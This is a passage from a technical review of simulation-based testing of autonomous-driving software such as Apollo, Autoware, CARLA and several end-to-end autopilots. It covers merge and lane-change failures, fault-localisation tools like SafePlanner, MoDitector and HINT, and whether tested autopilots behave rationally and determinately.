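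Apollo did start to change lanes but often could not finish. The 667 software failures happened mainly because it could not find a feasible way to continue during the lane change. In the 212 blockages, it stopped partway into the outer lane and the arriving vehicle could not get past. At 20 m/s, Apollo changed lanes safely only if the arriving vehicle was at least 190 metres behind and the front vehicle at least 210 metres ahead, compared with critical distances of 74.5 and 50 metres respectively.

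A software failure in these tests is hard to compare with a crash. On a real road, the consequences would depend on the backup system or the human driver, and the tests included neither.

### The switch from waiting to going

Li and colleagues call the switch from caution to progress the autopilots' "Achilles heel". The merges from a standstill show this most clearly. In the tests below, the front vehicle is 320 metres away, so only the arriving vehicle matters. The numbers are its starting distances in metres:

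| Autopilot | Calculated critical distance | Autopilot waits up to | Collides at | Merges safely from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 59.5 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
| Autoware | 60.3 | 200 | 205 | 210 |
| CARLA | 31.5 | 13.8 | 14.4–23.8 | 24.4 |
| LGSVL | 5.6 | 10.0 | 10.6–38.8 | 39.4 |

All four autopilots wait when the other car is close, go when it is far away, and crash at some distances in between. CARLA's autopilot starts going first when the other car is at less than half its critical distance. Autoware waits until the other car is at more than three times its critical distance and still crashes, so a more cautious threshold would not fix the problem by itself.

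Li and colleagues blame the accidents mainly on autopilots that overestimate what the car can do. This fits CARLA's merges, where the car pulled out without enough room, but not Autoware's collision at 205 metres, where the car had plenty of room but left nine seconds too late.

Extra room sometimes made the outcome worse. Starting from a standstill with the arriving vehicle 90 metres away, Apollo merged safely when the front vehicle was 5 to 30 metres ahead, waited when it was 35 to 85 metres ahead, and crashed when it was 90 metres or more ahead. Li and colleagues (2025) point out that testers who find such behaviour can no longer assume that a car will pass easier tests because it passed a hard one.

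The pattern is less informative at yield signs. From a standstill, Autoware waited inside the critical zone for arriving vehicles that started anywhere from 40 to 215 metres away, and LGSVL's autopilot never gave way safely. These failures count as part of the switch from waiting to crossing only if the switch is defined as running from the last safe wait to the first safe crossing. That definition includes nearly every failure, whatever its cause.

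Some merging collisions don't fit the pattern either. If the front vehicle was about 5 metres beyond the merging point, LGSVL often stopped its car at the edge of the main road, in the way of arriving traffic. An arriving vehicle, also driven by LGSVL, could then fail to stop and hit the stopped car, even if it had started 320 metres away, 14 seconds' drive at the speed limit.

The second copy of the software can also prevent crashes. When Apollo merged at 5 or 10 m/s, the arriving Apollo slowed down as it detected a car nearing the junction, so the ego vehicle could go first without accelerating hard. At 15 m/s, the ego vehicle stopped at the edge of the main road. If the arriving vehicle started between 90 and 150 metres away, it had time to steer around the ego vehicle within its own lane and usually passed first. If it started between 65 and 80 metres away, it stopped because it did not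 have time to steer around, and the ego vehicle usually went first. Apollo's low collision rate in merges is partly due to the arriving Apollo slowing down or steering around the ego vehicle, which another driver might not do.

### What the percentages mean

Every test contains a conflict with another car or a changing light, and the test generator adds more tests around the distances where the verdict changes. Failures are concentrated in those places, so the 27.31% is not an estimate of how often these autopilots fail on the road.

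On the original 40-metre grid, Autoware collided in 7 of 312 merges, or about 2%. With the generator's finer steps included, the rate rises to 18%. None of Apollo's eight merging collisions occurred on the original grid. Neither of Autoware's rates is more correct than the other, because each depends on which scenarios the tester chose to run.

The runs are not independent either. When the generator adds a new distance for the arriving vehicle, it tests that distance with a whole series of distances for the front vehicle, so a mistake that has nothing to do with the front vehicle appears repeatedly. Counting Apollo's 23 collisions as separate pieces of evidence would be misleading, because they all come from two starting distances for the arriving vehicle, 90 metres in the merges from a standstill and 60 metres in the lane changes at 10 m/s.

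The number of tests also depends on the results. Autoware never changed lanes, so the generator found no change in verdict to examine and stopped after 381 tests. Apollo's verdicts changed back and forth, so the generator produced 2,688. As a result, lane changes make up 58% of Apollo's tests but only 17% of Autoware's.

This makes the overall rates useless for ranking the four programs. Apollo and LGSVL both have overall rates of about 30%, but weighting the four situations equally gives Apollo 29% and LGSVL 50%. Autoware could not change lanes, yet including the lane-change tests improves its overall rate from 27% to 23%. The starting distances also differ between the programs.

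The 27.31% failure rate is better evidence about the test method than about the autopilots, and Li and colleagues cite it as proof that the method is effective. In their later presentation of CCTest, they also say that the tool outperforms existing ones at uncovering real defects. A high failure rate is good for a method meant to find faults, provided the faults are real and different from one another. The feasibility calculations address whether the faults are real, but the repeated collisions show that there are far fewer than 3,962 different faults.

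The most useful results are therefore the individual failures and the conditions that produce them. A developer who knows that Autoware pulls out into the side of a car that started 205 metres away can reproduce the failure and fix it, which they could not do from a claim that Autoware is 18% unsafe at merging.

### Limits of the experiment

Because Li and colleagues fixed the scheduling and random settings, each test case has only one verdict. With a different seed or normal scheduling, a crash that occurs at 205 metres but not at 200 or 210 might occur at a different distance, over a wider range of distances, or not at all. The experiment shows that the crash is possible, but not how likely it is from a given starting position.

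The cars driven by CARLA and LGSVL are also physically unrealistic. LGSVL's car stops from 20 m/s in 5 metres, an average deceleration of 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity. It goes from 0 to 60 km/h in 1.1 seconds. CARLA's car brakes at an average of more than 7 m/s² from every speed tested, and at 15.6 m/s² from 5 m/s. Li and colleagues accept that results from such cars have limited value.

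Unrealistically strong brakes mainly make the passes less reliable. CARLA's autopilot merged safely from a standstill with the arriving vehicle 24.4 metres away. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 35 metres to stop from 80 km/h, even if it reacts instantly, so the same merge could end in a crash with ordinary brakes. The failures still point to bad decisions, since LGSVL crashed in nearly a third of its merges even with brakes stronger than any real car's. Apollo and Autoware have much more realistic limits, so their results deserve more weight.

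The tests also left out perception errors, roundabouts and crossings with traffic from several sides.

Some of the similarities between autopilots might come from the test set-up. Apollo and Autoware both pulled out from a standstill just as the other car reached the merging point. They have different developers, but both ran in CARLA, using maps and a connecting bridge made by the same researchers. Li and colleagues say the bridge only passes data and does not affect the software's internal behaviour. Repeating the test with a different simulator and bridge would be a good way to check, since the same crash could happen if a car disappeared from the data too early.

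### From open-source software to robotaxis

Li and colleagues anticipate the objection that companies build commercial autopilots with much greater care. They reply that their results agree with observations from real roads, citing a 2023 *IEEE Spectrum* article by Mary Cummings. They also think other autopilots "very probably" have the same weakness at the switch from caution to progress.

The experiment supports this only modestly. Two of the four programs drive only simulated cars. The other two are more relevant, but their faults differ. Autoware did not change lanes at all, for instance, while Apollo tried to and got stuck. The four programs are not a sample that can be used to estimate how a company's private software would perform.

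There is reason to expect the same weakness in other autopilots, because any autopilot has to decide when a gap in traffic is big enough and then commit to that decision. Four separately written programs got this wrong in some way, so it makes sense to test a fifth for it. Whether a commercial system also fails will be unknown until someone runs the tests on it.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that developers should use traditional engineering for driving decisions and limit AI to perception. The 2024 experiment could not test this because it included no end-to-end system for comparison. Autoware's lane-change rule, which is traditionally engineered, kept the car in its lane in all 381 tests. The argument for such rules is that engineers can read them and find the mistake, as Li and colleagues did with the 313-metre gap.

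## From a failed verdict to its cause in the software

When Autoware pulled out into the side of a car that had started 205 metres away, the oracle's verdict was Ae, meaning that the ego vehicle hit the arriving vehicle. To fix this, a developer has to know which part of the software went wrong. These tests bypassed perception, but several explanations remain, and each would leave a different trace in the messages between Autoware's modules:

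| Where the fault might be | What the recorded messages would show |
|---|---|
| Simulator or bridge | The arriving vehicle is missing from the object list, or its position is out of date. |
| Prediction | The position is right, but the forecast has the vehicle arriving too late. |
| Planning | The forecast is right, but the planned path runs into it. |
| Control | The plan is to wait, but the car moves off. |
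| Configuration | Every module follows its rules, but a setting such as the required gap has a bad value. |

Engineers call the search for a failure's cause in the software *fault localisation*. When Kim and colleagues replayed the failures DriveFuzz had found, for instance, they checked whether the sensors had read the surroundings correctly.

### One failure, step by step

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 tests on the planner of Apollo 7.0 and recorded 520 failures. They sorted these into 156 groups by error message, planner decision and vehicle movement, then traced the groups to 15 causes. One cause accounted for 50 of the failures. Apollo starts in the rightmost of four lanes and has to reach a destination in the leftmost, but it never changes lanes.

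A developer could trace the fault as follows. The measurements and the patch come from the SafePlanner paper.

1. Replay the run from the same starting state. If the failure doesn't recur, timing or chance may be involved.
2. Shrink the scenario by removing the other vehicle. Apollo should still stay in its lane, because the check that stops it (step 4) uses only the map and a fixed setting.
3. Read the messages between modules. The routing module correctly lists lanes 4, 3, 2 and 1. The planner should then produce a reference line, a guide path along the lane, for lane 3, but it doesn't. The fault is therefore in the planner or in the data it uses.
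4. Find the condition that fails. The planner accepts a neighbouring lane only if the distance between the two lane centres is less than half of each lane's width plus a buffer. The map gives both widths as 3.5 metres and the buffer is 0.3 metres, so the limit is 1.75 + 1.75 + 0.3 = 3.8 metres. The measured distance is 3.88 metres.
5. Vary one parameter. With a buffer of 0.35 metres the limit is 3.85 metres and the check still fails. With 0.4 metres it passes.
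6. Patch the software and run the test again. After the patch, Apollo changed lanes at the right time, and Kim, Han and colleagues saw no side effects.

They call this a configuration error, but the map may also be wrong. Two adjoining lanes 3.5 metres wide should have centres 3.5 metres apart, but here a 38-centimetre strip between them belongs to neither lane. Developers usually make such maps by converting the simulator's own map, and the conversion may have introduced the gap. Correcting the map would also have made the test pass, so a successful rerun doesn't show whether the setting or the map was wrong.

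A failed lane change can also leave the car permanently stopped. Apollo stops at a stop sign by placing a virtual wall in front of the car, and only its stop-sign routine can remove the wall. In 48 failures, Apollo gave up on a lane change near a stop sign and planned a new route when the car's front end was already over the line. It then classified the situation as ordinary lane driving, so the wall stayed in place.

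Kim, Han and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes. Repairing ten of the other 11 would mean writing missing functions or changing the path-optimising algorithms, and changes to those algorithms could break scenarios that already worked.

### When two modules share the blame

In another SafePlanner failure, Apollo hits a stationary vehicle that it detects reliably only within about 20 metres. Kim, Han and colleagues calculate that braking at the maximum of 6 m/s² would stop the car in about 6.5 metres, and they attribute the crash to the planner's prioritising comfort over hard braking. Their figure implies a speed of about 8.8 m/s and leaves out the time braking takes to build up. With the jerk limits that Li and colleagues used for Apollo 8.0, the stopping distance would be about 14 metres, still within the 20 metres available. Harder braking could therefore have prevented the crash,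 but so could earlier detection.

One way to test such explanations is to replace a module with a perfect one and run the scenario again. If the violation disappears, the replaced module contributed to it. A simulator makes the replacement possible because it holds the true position of every car. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) describes a tool that works this way. In the crash with the stationary vehicle, replacing either module would probably prevent the collision, so both would count as causes.

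Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, avoid this ambiguity by searching for crashes in which only one module made an error. The tester picks a module, and the search favours runs in which that module's errors are large and the others' are small. They tested Pylot, an open-source modular driving program, in CARLA. The counts below are averages over three repeats, added up over four traffic situations:

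| Module | What counts as an error | Crashes found by MoDitector | Best older tool | Crashes avoided with corrected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detected outlines of objects overlap poorly with the true ones. | 55.3 | 18.3 | 89.2% |
| Prediction | Forecast paths differ from the real ones, after allowing for perception errors. | 75.3 | 25.3 | 89.3% |
| Planning | The planned path runs into a forecast one. | 71.7 | 34.3 | 100% |
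| Control | The car's position or speed departs from the plan. | 14.3 | 7.0 | 100% |

In total, MoDitector found 216.7 crashes with a single cause, and the best older tool, BehAVExplor, found 79.0. Random testing found about 70, so searching for crashes in general is hardly better than random testing at finding this kind. The figures for each module are a fairer comparison than the totals, because MoDitector needs a separate search for every module, while one undirected search can find failures of all four.

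The last column comes from rerunning each crash with the blamed module's output corrected. For perception and prediction, Wang and colleagues substituted the true positions and movements, which is a meaningful test. For planning and control, they substituted immediate braking, which would prevent many collisions whatever their cause, so the 100% is weak evidence that the planner or controller was at fault.

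MoDitector also considers only errors in the last half-second before the crash. Apollo's crash with the stationary vehicle would therefore count as a pure planning failure, because the late detection happened more than two seconds before the impact.

Crashes often have no single clear cause. When Wang and colleagues ran two older search tools on Pylot, 47 of AV-Fuzzer's 98 crashes and 190 of BehAVExplor's 265 did not meet the one-module condition, usually because several modules had made errors. Errors are also common in runs that end well. Wang and colleagues added moderate noise to one module's output in 100 uneventful runs, and on average only 6% of the runs failed with noise in perception, 15% with noise in planning and 17% with noise in prediction. An odd message in the log is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

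### From the module to the code

Knowing which module is at fault still leaves a lot of code to read. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a car driven by Apollo that stays behind a nearly stationary car, despite having room to overtake, because its prediction module wrongly forecasts that the other car will get in the way. The module has more than 29,000 lines of code, and the bug is one condition in a filter that makes it throw out correct forecasts for nearby vehicles.

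Their tool, HINT, uses language models to find such lines, whereas DiaVio, described earlier, identifies only who caused a violation. HINT first turns the recording into a bird's-eye picture and a written description of the failure. A model then proposes which module is at fault, runs a scripted check on the recorded messages, and rejects or refines the proposal. The model has to separate the original error from its consequences, since a planner that receives a bad forecast will produce a bad plan.

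HINT then lists the pieces of code in that module that were probably active during the failure. For each piece, one model describes what the code should do, using only the design documents, and another describes what it does, using only the code. HINT puts the places where the two descriptions disagree at the top of its list of possible causes. The first model isn't shown the code so that it doesn't mistake what the code does for what it was meant to do.

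Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on Apollo 9.0 with nine real bugs from Apollo's history and 63 that they had inserted. HINT's first five suggestions included the faulty class (a unit of related functions) for seven of the nine real bugs, and its first suggestion was correct for four. Claude Code, a general programming agent running on the same language model, included the faulty class in its first five suggestions for five of the real bugs. That difference is only two bugs, but the gap was wider on the inserted bugs, where the counts were 42 for HINT and 18 for Claude Code.

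Every bug in the test led to a visible failure within five seconds, and none was a perception bug. HINT also assumes that one module is mainly responsible for a failure. A failure like Apollo's, which combined late detection with gentle braking, would not fit that assumption.

### What developers have fixed, and the role of settings

Past repairs give a broader picture of where faults occur. In the best-known study of them, Garcia and colleagues (2020) examined 499 bugs from the public code of Apollo and Autoware, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). They sorted the bugs into 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 affected components. Incorrect configuration caused 136 of the bugs (27.25%).

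That share doesn't measure driving faults alone, because configuration also caused 97.5% of build failures, in which the software doesn't compile or install and so never controls a vehicle. The sample is also limited to bugs that someone noticed and repaired.

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examines bug fixes, again in Apollo and Autoware, and links them to 2,473 instances of symptoms. Corrections to how data passes through the program were frequent, occurring 364 times across many symptoms. Zheng and colleagues cite this study as evidence that planning is the main source of failures.

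The software's settings can also make a car drive badly even though it starts normally. In *Misconfiguration Software Testing for Failure Emergence in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2024) counted 1,943 settings in Apollo and 2,475 in Autoware, many with no documented range. Nobody can test all the combinations, because each one needs its own simulation run and a 30-second scenario takes about 30 seconds to simulate.

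ConfVE takes scenarios from existing test generators and keeps the traffic the same while a genetic algorithm changes the driving software's settings. It reports only violations that don't occur with the default settings. It found 1,818 distinct violations of nine types. In one case, ConfVE raised Apollo's penalty for acceleration from 1.0 to 8,988.8, and Apollo then changed lanes so slowly that it spent too long straddling the line.

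The defect is that Apollo accepts the value 8,988.8 without a warning. This is hardly a flaw in its driving, since no sensible engineer would choose that value. ConfVE's results are most useful for working out safe ranges for the settings, especially for companies that adapt the software to their own vehicles. They also mean that a test report should list the settings as well as the version number, since a verdict on the default settings may not hold for a customised car.

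### New scenarios with the same cause

A repair that makes the original test pass may work only for that exact scenario, so a developer also needs variations that would trigger the same fault. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) generates these variations from failures that DriveFuzz has found in Autoware running in CARLA.

A repeated verdict does not show that the cause is the same. In one case from Bug2Scenario, the ego vehicle collides with another road user in its path. When a language model received only a summary of the scenario and the label "collision", it produced a scenario in which Autoware ran a red light instead. Bug2Scenario first has the model use the recorded evidence to describe how the original failure happened and what has to stay the same. The model then suggests changes to the traffic, route or weather, and ordinary code turns these into a runnable test. Two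 doctoral students judged from videos and logs whether the new run had failed in the same way.

Cao and colleagues chose 30 failures and had six language models produce one variation of each, with and without the description of the mechanism:

| Result, out of 180 variations | Bug2Scenario | Summary and label only |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly the same mechanism | 65 (36%) | 53 (29%) |
| Clearly or partly the same mechanism | 99 (55%) | 80 (44%) |

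The difference in the first row is not statistically significant (p = 0.104), but the one in the second row is (p = 0.011). The second result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the test treats the 180 pairs as independent although they come from only 30 failures. For nine failures, no model produced a clear match at first. With feedback from the failed attempts, three of the nine were matched within two more rounds, and another two rounds added none.

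The paper concludes that the method produces "reliable" regression tests, but nearly two-thirds of the variations did not clearly reproduce the mechanism, so someone has to check each one. The mechanism also describes what happened on the road, such as another vehicle blocking the route, not a fault in the code, so two different bugs in Autoware could produce the same description. A stronger check would be to repair a known bug and see whether all the variations then pass.

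### What access to the code adds

If a car drifts off its planned path, a black-box tester can't tell whether the planner produced an impossible manoeuvre or the controller steered badly. Ishii changed the code of Autoware's controller so that it also published the point it was aiming for and the speed the car should have there. The monitor described earlier could then check, at each step, whether the controller was within the conditions of the proof.

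In the simulated drives, the car never missed its target while all the conditions held. If it does miss, the log should therefore show which condition failed and when, greatly narrowing the search. With margins of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the car missed the target in 5.7% of the recorded stretches in a simple simulator and 10.3% in AWSIM. In AWSIM, however, 19 of the 163 drives left no log because planning or control had failed outright, and Ishii could not find the exact cause of the failures there.

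Testers with access to the code can also see what a test has missed. Kim, Han and colleagues found that their 20,635 tests covered 84% of the functions in the planning code they examined, but only 63% of the possible outcomes of its decisions. One stage of the right turn at traffic lights, in which the car should creep forward, never ran because the car always exceeded the speed above which Apollo skips it. To someone without access to the code, these runs would have looked like successful tests of the whole turn.

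### What a carmaker can use

Carmakers have their own code and logs, so they can do the white-box work that outsiders can do only on open-source software. Their difficulties are mostly practical. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers on testing to 21 practitioners at one large carmaker. Sixteen of the papers are about generating difficult scenarios, and the other is about coverage.

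The practitioners rated CCTest, Li and colleagues' critical-configuration method, highly valuable because differences between systems are clearest near the limit of what a car can manage. They also saw a use for CoCoMagic, which compares two versions of a driving system to find scenarios in which their violations differ. It then derives readable rules about the conditions involved, which could help a developer find out what an update has broken.

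The practitioners were more doubtful about methods that need many tools in sequence or produce unrealistic traffic. AutoFuzz seemed promising, but many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives, which its systems can't freely alter. This would also make it harder to shrink a scenario or vary one parameter. The practitioners also had no common framework for comparing the methods, and they based their opinions on presentations at a single company rather than on trying the tools.

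The practitioners ranked two questions about end-to-end driving highest: how it changes the testing strategy, and how to argue that the testing is complete. MoDitector and HINT rely on the driving software having separate modules, and Zheng and colleagues say that end-to-end systems would be "a different setting". A developer can still replay a failure of an end-to-end system, remove cars from the scene and change one distance at a time. But there may be no object list or forecast to inspect, and no faulty condition like Apollo's 3.8-metre limit to correct.

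## What one passed test says about others

A tester can try only a sample of the speeds and distances a car will meet, and has to infer the rest. If Apollo merges safely ahead of a car 105 metres away, it seems reasonable to infer that it would also do so at 160 metres. Li and colleagues (2025) argue that most test methods rely on two such assumptions without checking them. *Rationality* means that an autopilot that passes a harder test also passes every easier test of the same kind. *Determinacy* means that an autopilot restarted midway through a manoeuvre continues it in the same way. None of the eight open autopilots they examined had both properties.

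### Rationality

A test is easier if the other cars leave more room, as in the criticality order described earlier. A rational autopilot that passes one test will also pass every easier one, so testers can skip those. In one of Li and colleagues' 2024 merging tests, Apollo started at 10 m/s and safely went ahead of the arriving vehicle, which was 105 metres away, with the front vehicle 5 metres beyond the merging point. They ran another 95 tests at that speed in which neither distance was smaller, and Apollo passed them all. For a rational autopilot, those 95 tests would have been unnecessary. But a tester can't establish from outside that an autopilot is rational without running many of the easier tests.

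LGSVL's lane changes show how the assumption can fail. In the tests below, the ego vehicle starts at 20 m/s and the arriving vehicle is 30 metres behind the merging point:

| Front vehicle's distance beyond the merging point | What the ego vehicle does |
|---|---|
| 0 m | Stays in its lane |
| 5 or 10 m | Changes lanes safely |
| 15 m or more | Changes lanes and hits the arriving vehicle |

A tester who stopped after the passes at 5 and 10 metres would have expected more room ahead to make the manoeuvre easier.

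The second test has more room ahead, but it isn't always clearly easier, because the arriving vehicle also reacts to the front vehicle and can approach faster when that vehicle is further away. This may explain why, in the earlier merges from a standstill, Apollo went first safely with little room ahead but crashed with more. An arriving Apollo at 80 km/h needs 59.5 metres to stop. If a stationary car is 5 metres beyond the merging point, the arriving Apollo has to start braking about 55 metres before that point, which gives the ego vehicle more time. If the stationary car is 90 metres beyond it, the arriving Apollo can keep its speed up to the merging point.

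This explanation fits the LGSVL tests less well. LGSVL's car can stop from 80 km/h in only 5.6 metres, so it does not need to slow down earlier for a front vehicle 10 metres beyond the merging point.

The 2025 definition of an easier test avoids the problem by fixing the other cars' movements in advance. But the results for the four modular autopilots come from the 2024 tests, in which another copy of the autopilot drove the arriving vehicle.

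### Determinacy and determinism

An autopilot is *deterministic* if the same test always produces the same drive. Determinacy concerns two different tests, the second of which starts from a point on the path of the first. In Li and colleagues' notation, q is the state of the ego vehicle, s is the state of its surroundings, and pol is the drive that the autopilot produces. Determinacy requires that

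pol(q₀, s₀ … sₙ) = pol(q₀, s₀ … sᵢ₋₁) followed by pol(qᵢ, sᵢ … sₙ)

Running the whole test gives the same result as stopping the simulation partway and restarting it from the state the car had reached.

An autopilot can be determinate or deterministic without being both. One that chooses at random whether to wait or go, but always carries out its choice in the same way, even after a restart, is determinate but not deterministic. Apollo with multithreading switched off is deterministic, since it brakes the same way each time a tester repeats a test, but its braking is not determinate.

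A ten-second run at ten ticks per second passes through about 100 states. If the autopilot is determinate, passing that run also covers a test started from each of those states. Otherwise, the tester has learned only about that run.

### Why braking breaks determinacy

According to Li and colleagues' 2024 figures, Apollo needs 50.0 metres to stop from 20 m/s. By the time it has slowed to 15 m/s, it has 20.4 metres left, and that is enough. But if a test starts Apollo at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 metres. Autoware and CARLA's autopilot have the same problem:

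| Autopilot | Distance left at 15 m/s when braking from 20 m/s | Distance needed when starting at 15 m/s | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 20.4 m | 31.7 m | 11.3 m |
| Autoware | 23.6 m | 29.8 m | 6.2 m |
| CARLA | 13.8 m | 15.8 m | 2.0 m |

This is because the braking rate depends on how long the car has been braking, as well as on its speed. Apollo takes 1.5 seconds to reach its maximum braking rate of 6 m/s². If it starts braking at 20 m/s, it has reached that maximum by the time it slows to 15 m/s. If it starts at 15 m/s, it travels about 20 metres before reaching the maximum and is still moving at more than 10 m/s. By then it would be almost touching an obstacle that was 20.4 metres ahead when braking began.

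Constant deceleration avoids this. At a steady rate b, a car travels (v² − v′²)/2b metres while slowing from v to v′, and another v′²/2b while stopping from v′. The total is v²/2b, the same as stopping directly from v. For example, with b at 5 m/s², a car stops from 20 m/s in 40 metres. It slows to 15 m/s in the first 17.5 metres and stops in the remaining 22.5, the same distance a car starting at 15 m/s needs.

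The braking rate doesn't have to be constant, as long as it depends only on the car's current state. LGSVL's braking weakens as the car slows down, but depends only on speed. It stops the car from 20 m/s in 5 metres and from 15 m/s in 3.75 metres, which is consistent. LGSVL is the only one of the eight autopilots with determinate braking, although no real car could brake that hard.

The differences are larger at motorway speeds. Li and colleagues (2025) compared a car starting at 27.5 m/s with one that had slowed to 27.5 m/s from 30 m/s. The car starting at 27.5 m/s needed 26.0 metres more to stop with Apollo and 22.1 metres more with Autoware.

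They conclude that even checking whether a car brakes for an obstacle may take an infinite number of tests, which seems too pessimistic. A real car doesn't lose its braking halfway through a stop, so the restart creates a situation that would not occur on the road. If a tester also restored the car's current deceleration, a planner like Apollo's could in principle continue as before. This adds only one more variable to cover.

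Passing one test supports conclusions about others in only one direction. A car that can stop in 31.7 metres from 15 m/s can also stop in that distance if it is already braking. But a successful stop from 20 m/s does not show how much room a car cruising at 15 m/s needs.

### A crash on a path that had worked

Acceleration is a more serious case, because the ego vehicle is trying to clear a junction before another car arrives. Li and colleagues give an example with CARLA's autopilot at a crossing with a yield sign:

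| | Original test | Restarted test |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's speed | 5.0 m/s | 6.3 m/s |
| Ego vehicle's distance from the critical zone | 11.05 m | 8.35 m |
| Arriving vehicle's distance | 27.6 m | 20.75 m |
| Result | Crosses safely and stops behind the front vehicle | Collides in the critical zone |

The second test starts from a state the car passed through in the first test, 2.7 metres along its path. This time the car accelerated less strongly and did not get clear in time.

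The restart may have erased some of the autopilot's internal state, such as its throttle setting. This failure is still more worrying than the braking example, because the car could have reached the same speed and position in another way, such as by cruising at 6.3 m/s, and the autopilot would then have had to decide whether it could cross. In the restarted test it decided to cross but did not accelerate hard enough, although the first run had shown that the car could clear the junction from there if it was already accelerating.

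Restarting can also cause the opposite error. A car that accelerates faster after the restart will leave the junction sooner but may be too fast to stop behind the vehicle in front, so a tester can't treat the restarted test as simply harder or easier. Li and colleagues found that none of the eight autopilots was determinate in acceleration.

### Results for eight autopilots

The eight are the four modular autopilots from the 2024 tests and four end-to-end ones: InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. Li and colleagues sort their failures into five main types:

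- **T, transition failure:** the car drives unsafely around the point where it switches from waiting to going.
- **S, irrational safety failure:** the car passes a harder test but fails an easier one.
- **C, irrational over-caution:** the car waits in an easier test after going safely in a harder one.
- **N, never goes:** from a given starting speed, the car does not proceed at any of the distances where it could.
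- **U, always unsafe:** from a given starting speed, the car breaks a safety property at every distance.

The percentages below are shares of the test cases. For N and U, the figures count starting states.

| Autopilot | Merge | Lane change | Crossing with a yield sign | Crossing with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | T 0.8%, C 12.7% | T 29.4%, S 3.9% | T 55.4% | T 27.9% |
| Autoware | T 18.0% | N 4 of 4 | T 61.2% | T 16.7% |
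| CARLA | T 9.0% | T 17.5%, N 2 of 4 | T 47.5% | N 2 of 4 |
| LGSVL | T 31.5% | T 10.5% | T 58.1% | U 4 of 4 |
| InterFuser | T 5.1%, S 1.7% | T 12.5%, S 3.8% | T 65.5% | T 6.7% |
| MILE | T 9.5% | N 2 of 2 | T 60.3% | T 16.0%, S 7.3% |
| Transfuser | T 6.8%, S 4.2% | N 2 of 2 | T 71.5% | N 2 of 2 |
| LMDrive | T 2.5%, S 4.9% | N 2 of 2 | U 2 of 2 | U 2 of 2 |

The 61.2% defect rate given for Autoware at yield signs is almost certainly a mistake. The 2024 paper reports 329 defects in 849 tests, which is 38.8%, so 61.2% is the share of tests that Autoware passed.

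The results for LMDrive are also unreliable, because the paper's text and table disagree in several places. The table lists it as always unsafe at yield signs from both starting states, but according to the text this happened from only one. The text also describes LMDrive taking the wrong route at yield signs and traffic lights, a type of failure the table leaves out. The table may have counted these as safety failures. According to the text, all eight autopilots had transition failures in at least two situations, but the table shows them for LMDrive only in merges. LMDrive is also missing from the text's list of autopilots that never changed lanes.

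Li and colleagues conclude that five of the eight autopilots, Apollo and all four end-to-end ones, are not rational. That count depends on how they classified the failures. They label almost every defect from 2024 in the modular autopilots a "transition failure", including all of LGSVL's lane-change collisions. But the LGSVL collisions in the example above fit the stated definition of an irrational safety failure, so by that definition at least six of the eight autopilots are not rational. Apollo's eight merging collisions also fit the definition, unless the arriving car's reaction explains them.

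In other cases the label may be too harsh. Much of Apollo's irrational over-caution comes from the merges at 15 m/s described earlier, in which the arriving Apollo sometimes stopped for the ego vehicle and sometimes steered around it. Both cars contributed to the resulting poor use of the road.

Irrational safety failures appear more often among the end-to-end autopilots, but the table doesn't show that modular autopilots are generally better. In merges, transition failures range from 2.5% to 9.5% for the end-to-end autopilots and from 0.8% to 31.5% for the modular ones. Some end-to-end autopilots, such as InterFuser, drive slowly, which makes merging easier. But the end-to-end autopilots had to interpret simulated sensor data, while the modular ones received the true positions of the other cars. An end-to-end autopilot that fails an easier test might therefore have made a poor decision or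 failed to see a more distant car.

### Equivalent tests

A tester can also look for inconsistency by running two versions of a test that should have the same result. For example, the tester can rotate the whole scene on the map so that the ego vehicle approaches from the south instead of the west. The distances and speeds stay the same, so the same ways of driving are safe. According to Li and colleagues, autopilots sometimes pass one version and fail the other.

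Another method is to add a car that should make no difference, such as one behind the arriving vehicle. In the earlier example, this change made LMDrive wait instead of merging. Both responses were safe, so an oracle checking each run separately would have recorded two passes.

These comparisons resemble *metamorphic testing*, in which a tester changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. Their main advantage is that the tester doesn't need to know how hard the car can brake or where the critical distance lies. Rationality tests have the same advantage if the tester gives the car more room and checks that it doesn't do worse.

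However, the two versions must be equivalent. For an autopilot that uses cameras, rotating the scene can also change the shadows or the buildings in view. If the car then drives differently, the tester has found a sensitivity to appearance, which is useful to know but may be unrelated to how the planner handles distances.

Testers can also use equivalence to find out whether many crashes are repeats of a few cases. DoppelTest, the tool described earlier in which copies of the software drive every car, generated 330 scenarios, and 52 ended in accidents. Li and colleagues found only four distinct cases among the 52. The rest differed from these only in objects that should not have affected the driving. But such objects do affect some autopilots, so a tester should group failures this way only after checking that the cars behaved alike.

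### How much a set of tests covers

Coverage includes both the road layouts and the movements of the cars. Random routes cover unusual layouts poorly. CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, for instance, so a car could complete many random drives without entering one. Testers can instead list the kinds of junction they want and build a test for each.

The movements are harder to cover because speeds and distances vary continuously. Li and colleagues' solution is to divide the ego vehicle's speeds into intervals and calculate how much room it needs at each end. It works as follows for an Apollo that starts 20 metres from the merging point on an 80 km/h road, using the 2024 formulas:

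| Ego vehicle's speed | Arriving vehicle must be at least | Front vehicle must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 124 m away | 15 m beyond the merging point |
| 10 m/s | 99 m away | 23 m beyond the merging point |

The slower car needs more room behind because it takes longer to reach the merging point, and the faster car needs more room ahead to stop. A car travelling at any speed between the two can therefore go first safely if the arriving vehicle is at least 124 metres away and the front vehicle is at least 23 metres beyond the merging point. Smaller distances may also be safe at some of those speeds, but these calculations do not cover them. Narrower speed intervals leave out less of the safe region, and Li and colleagues define coverage as the share of that region that the calculations include.

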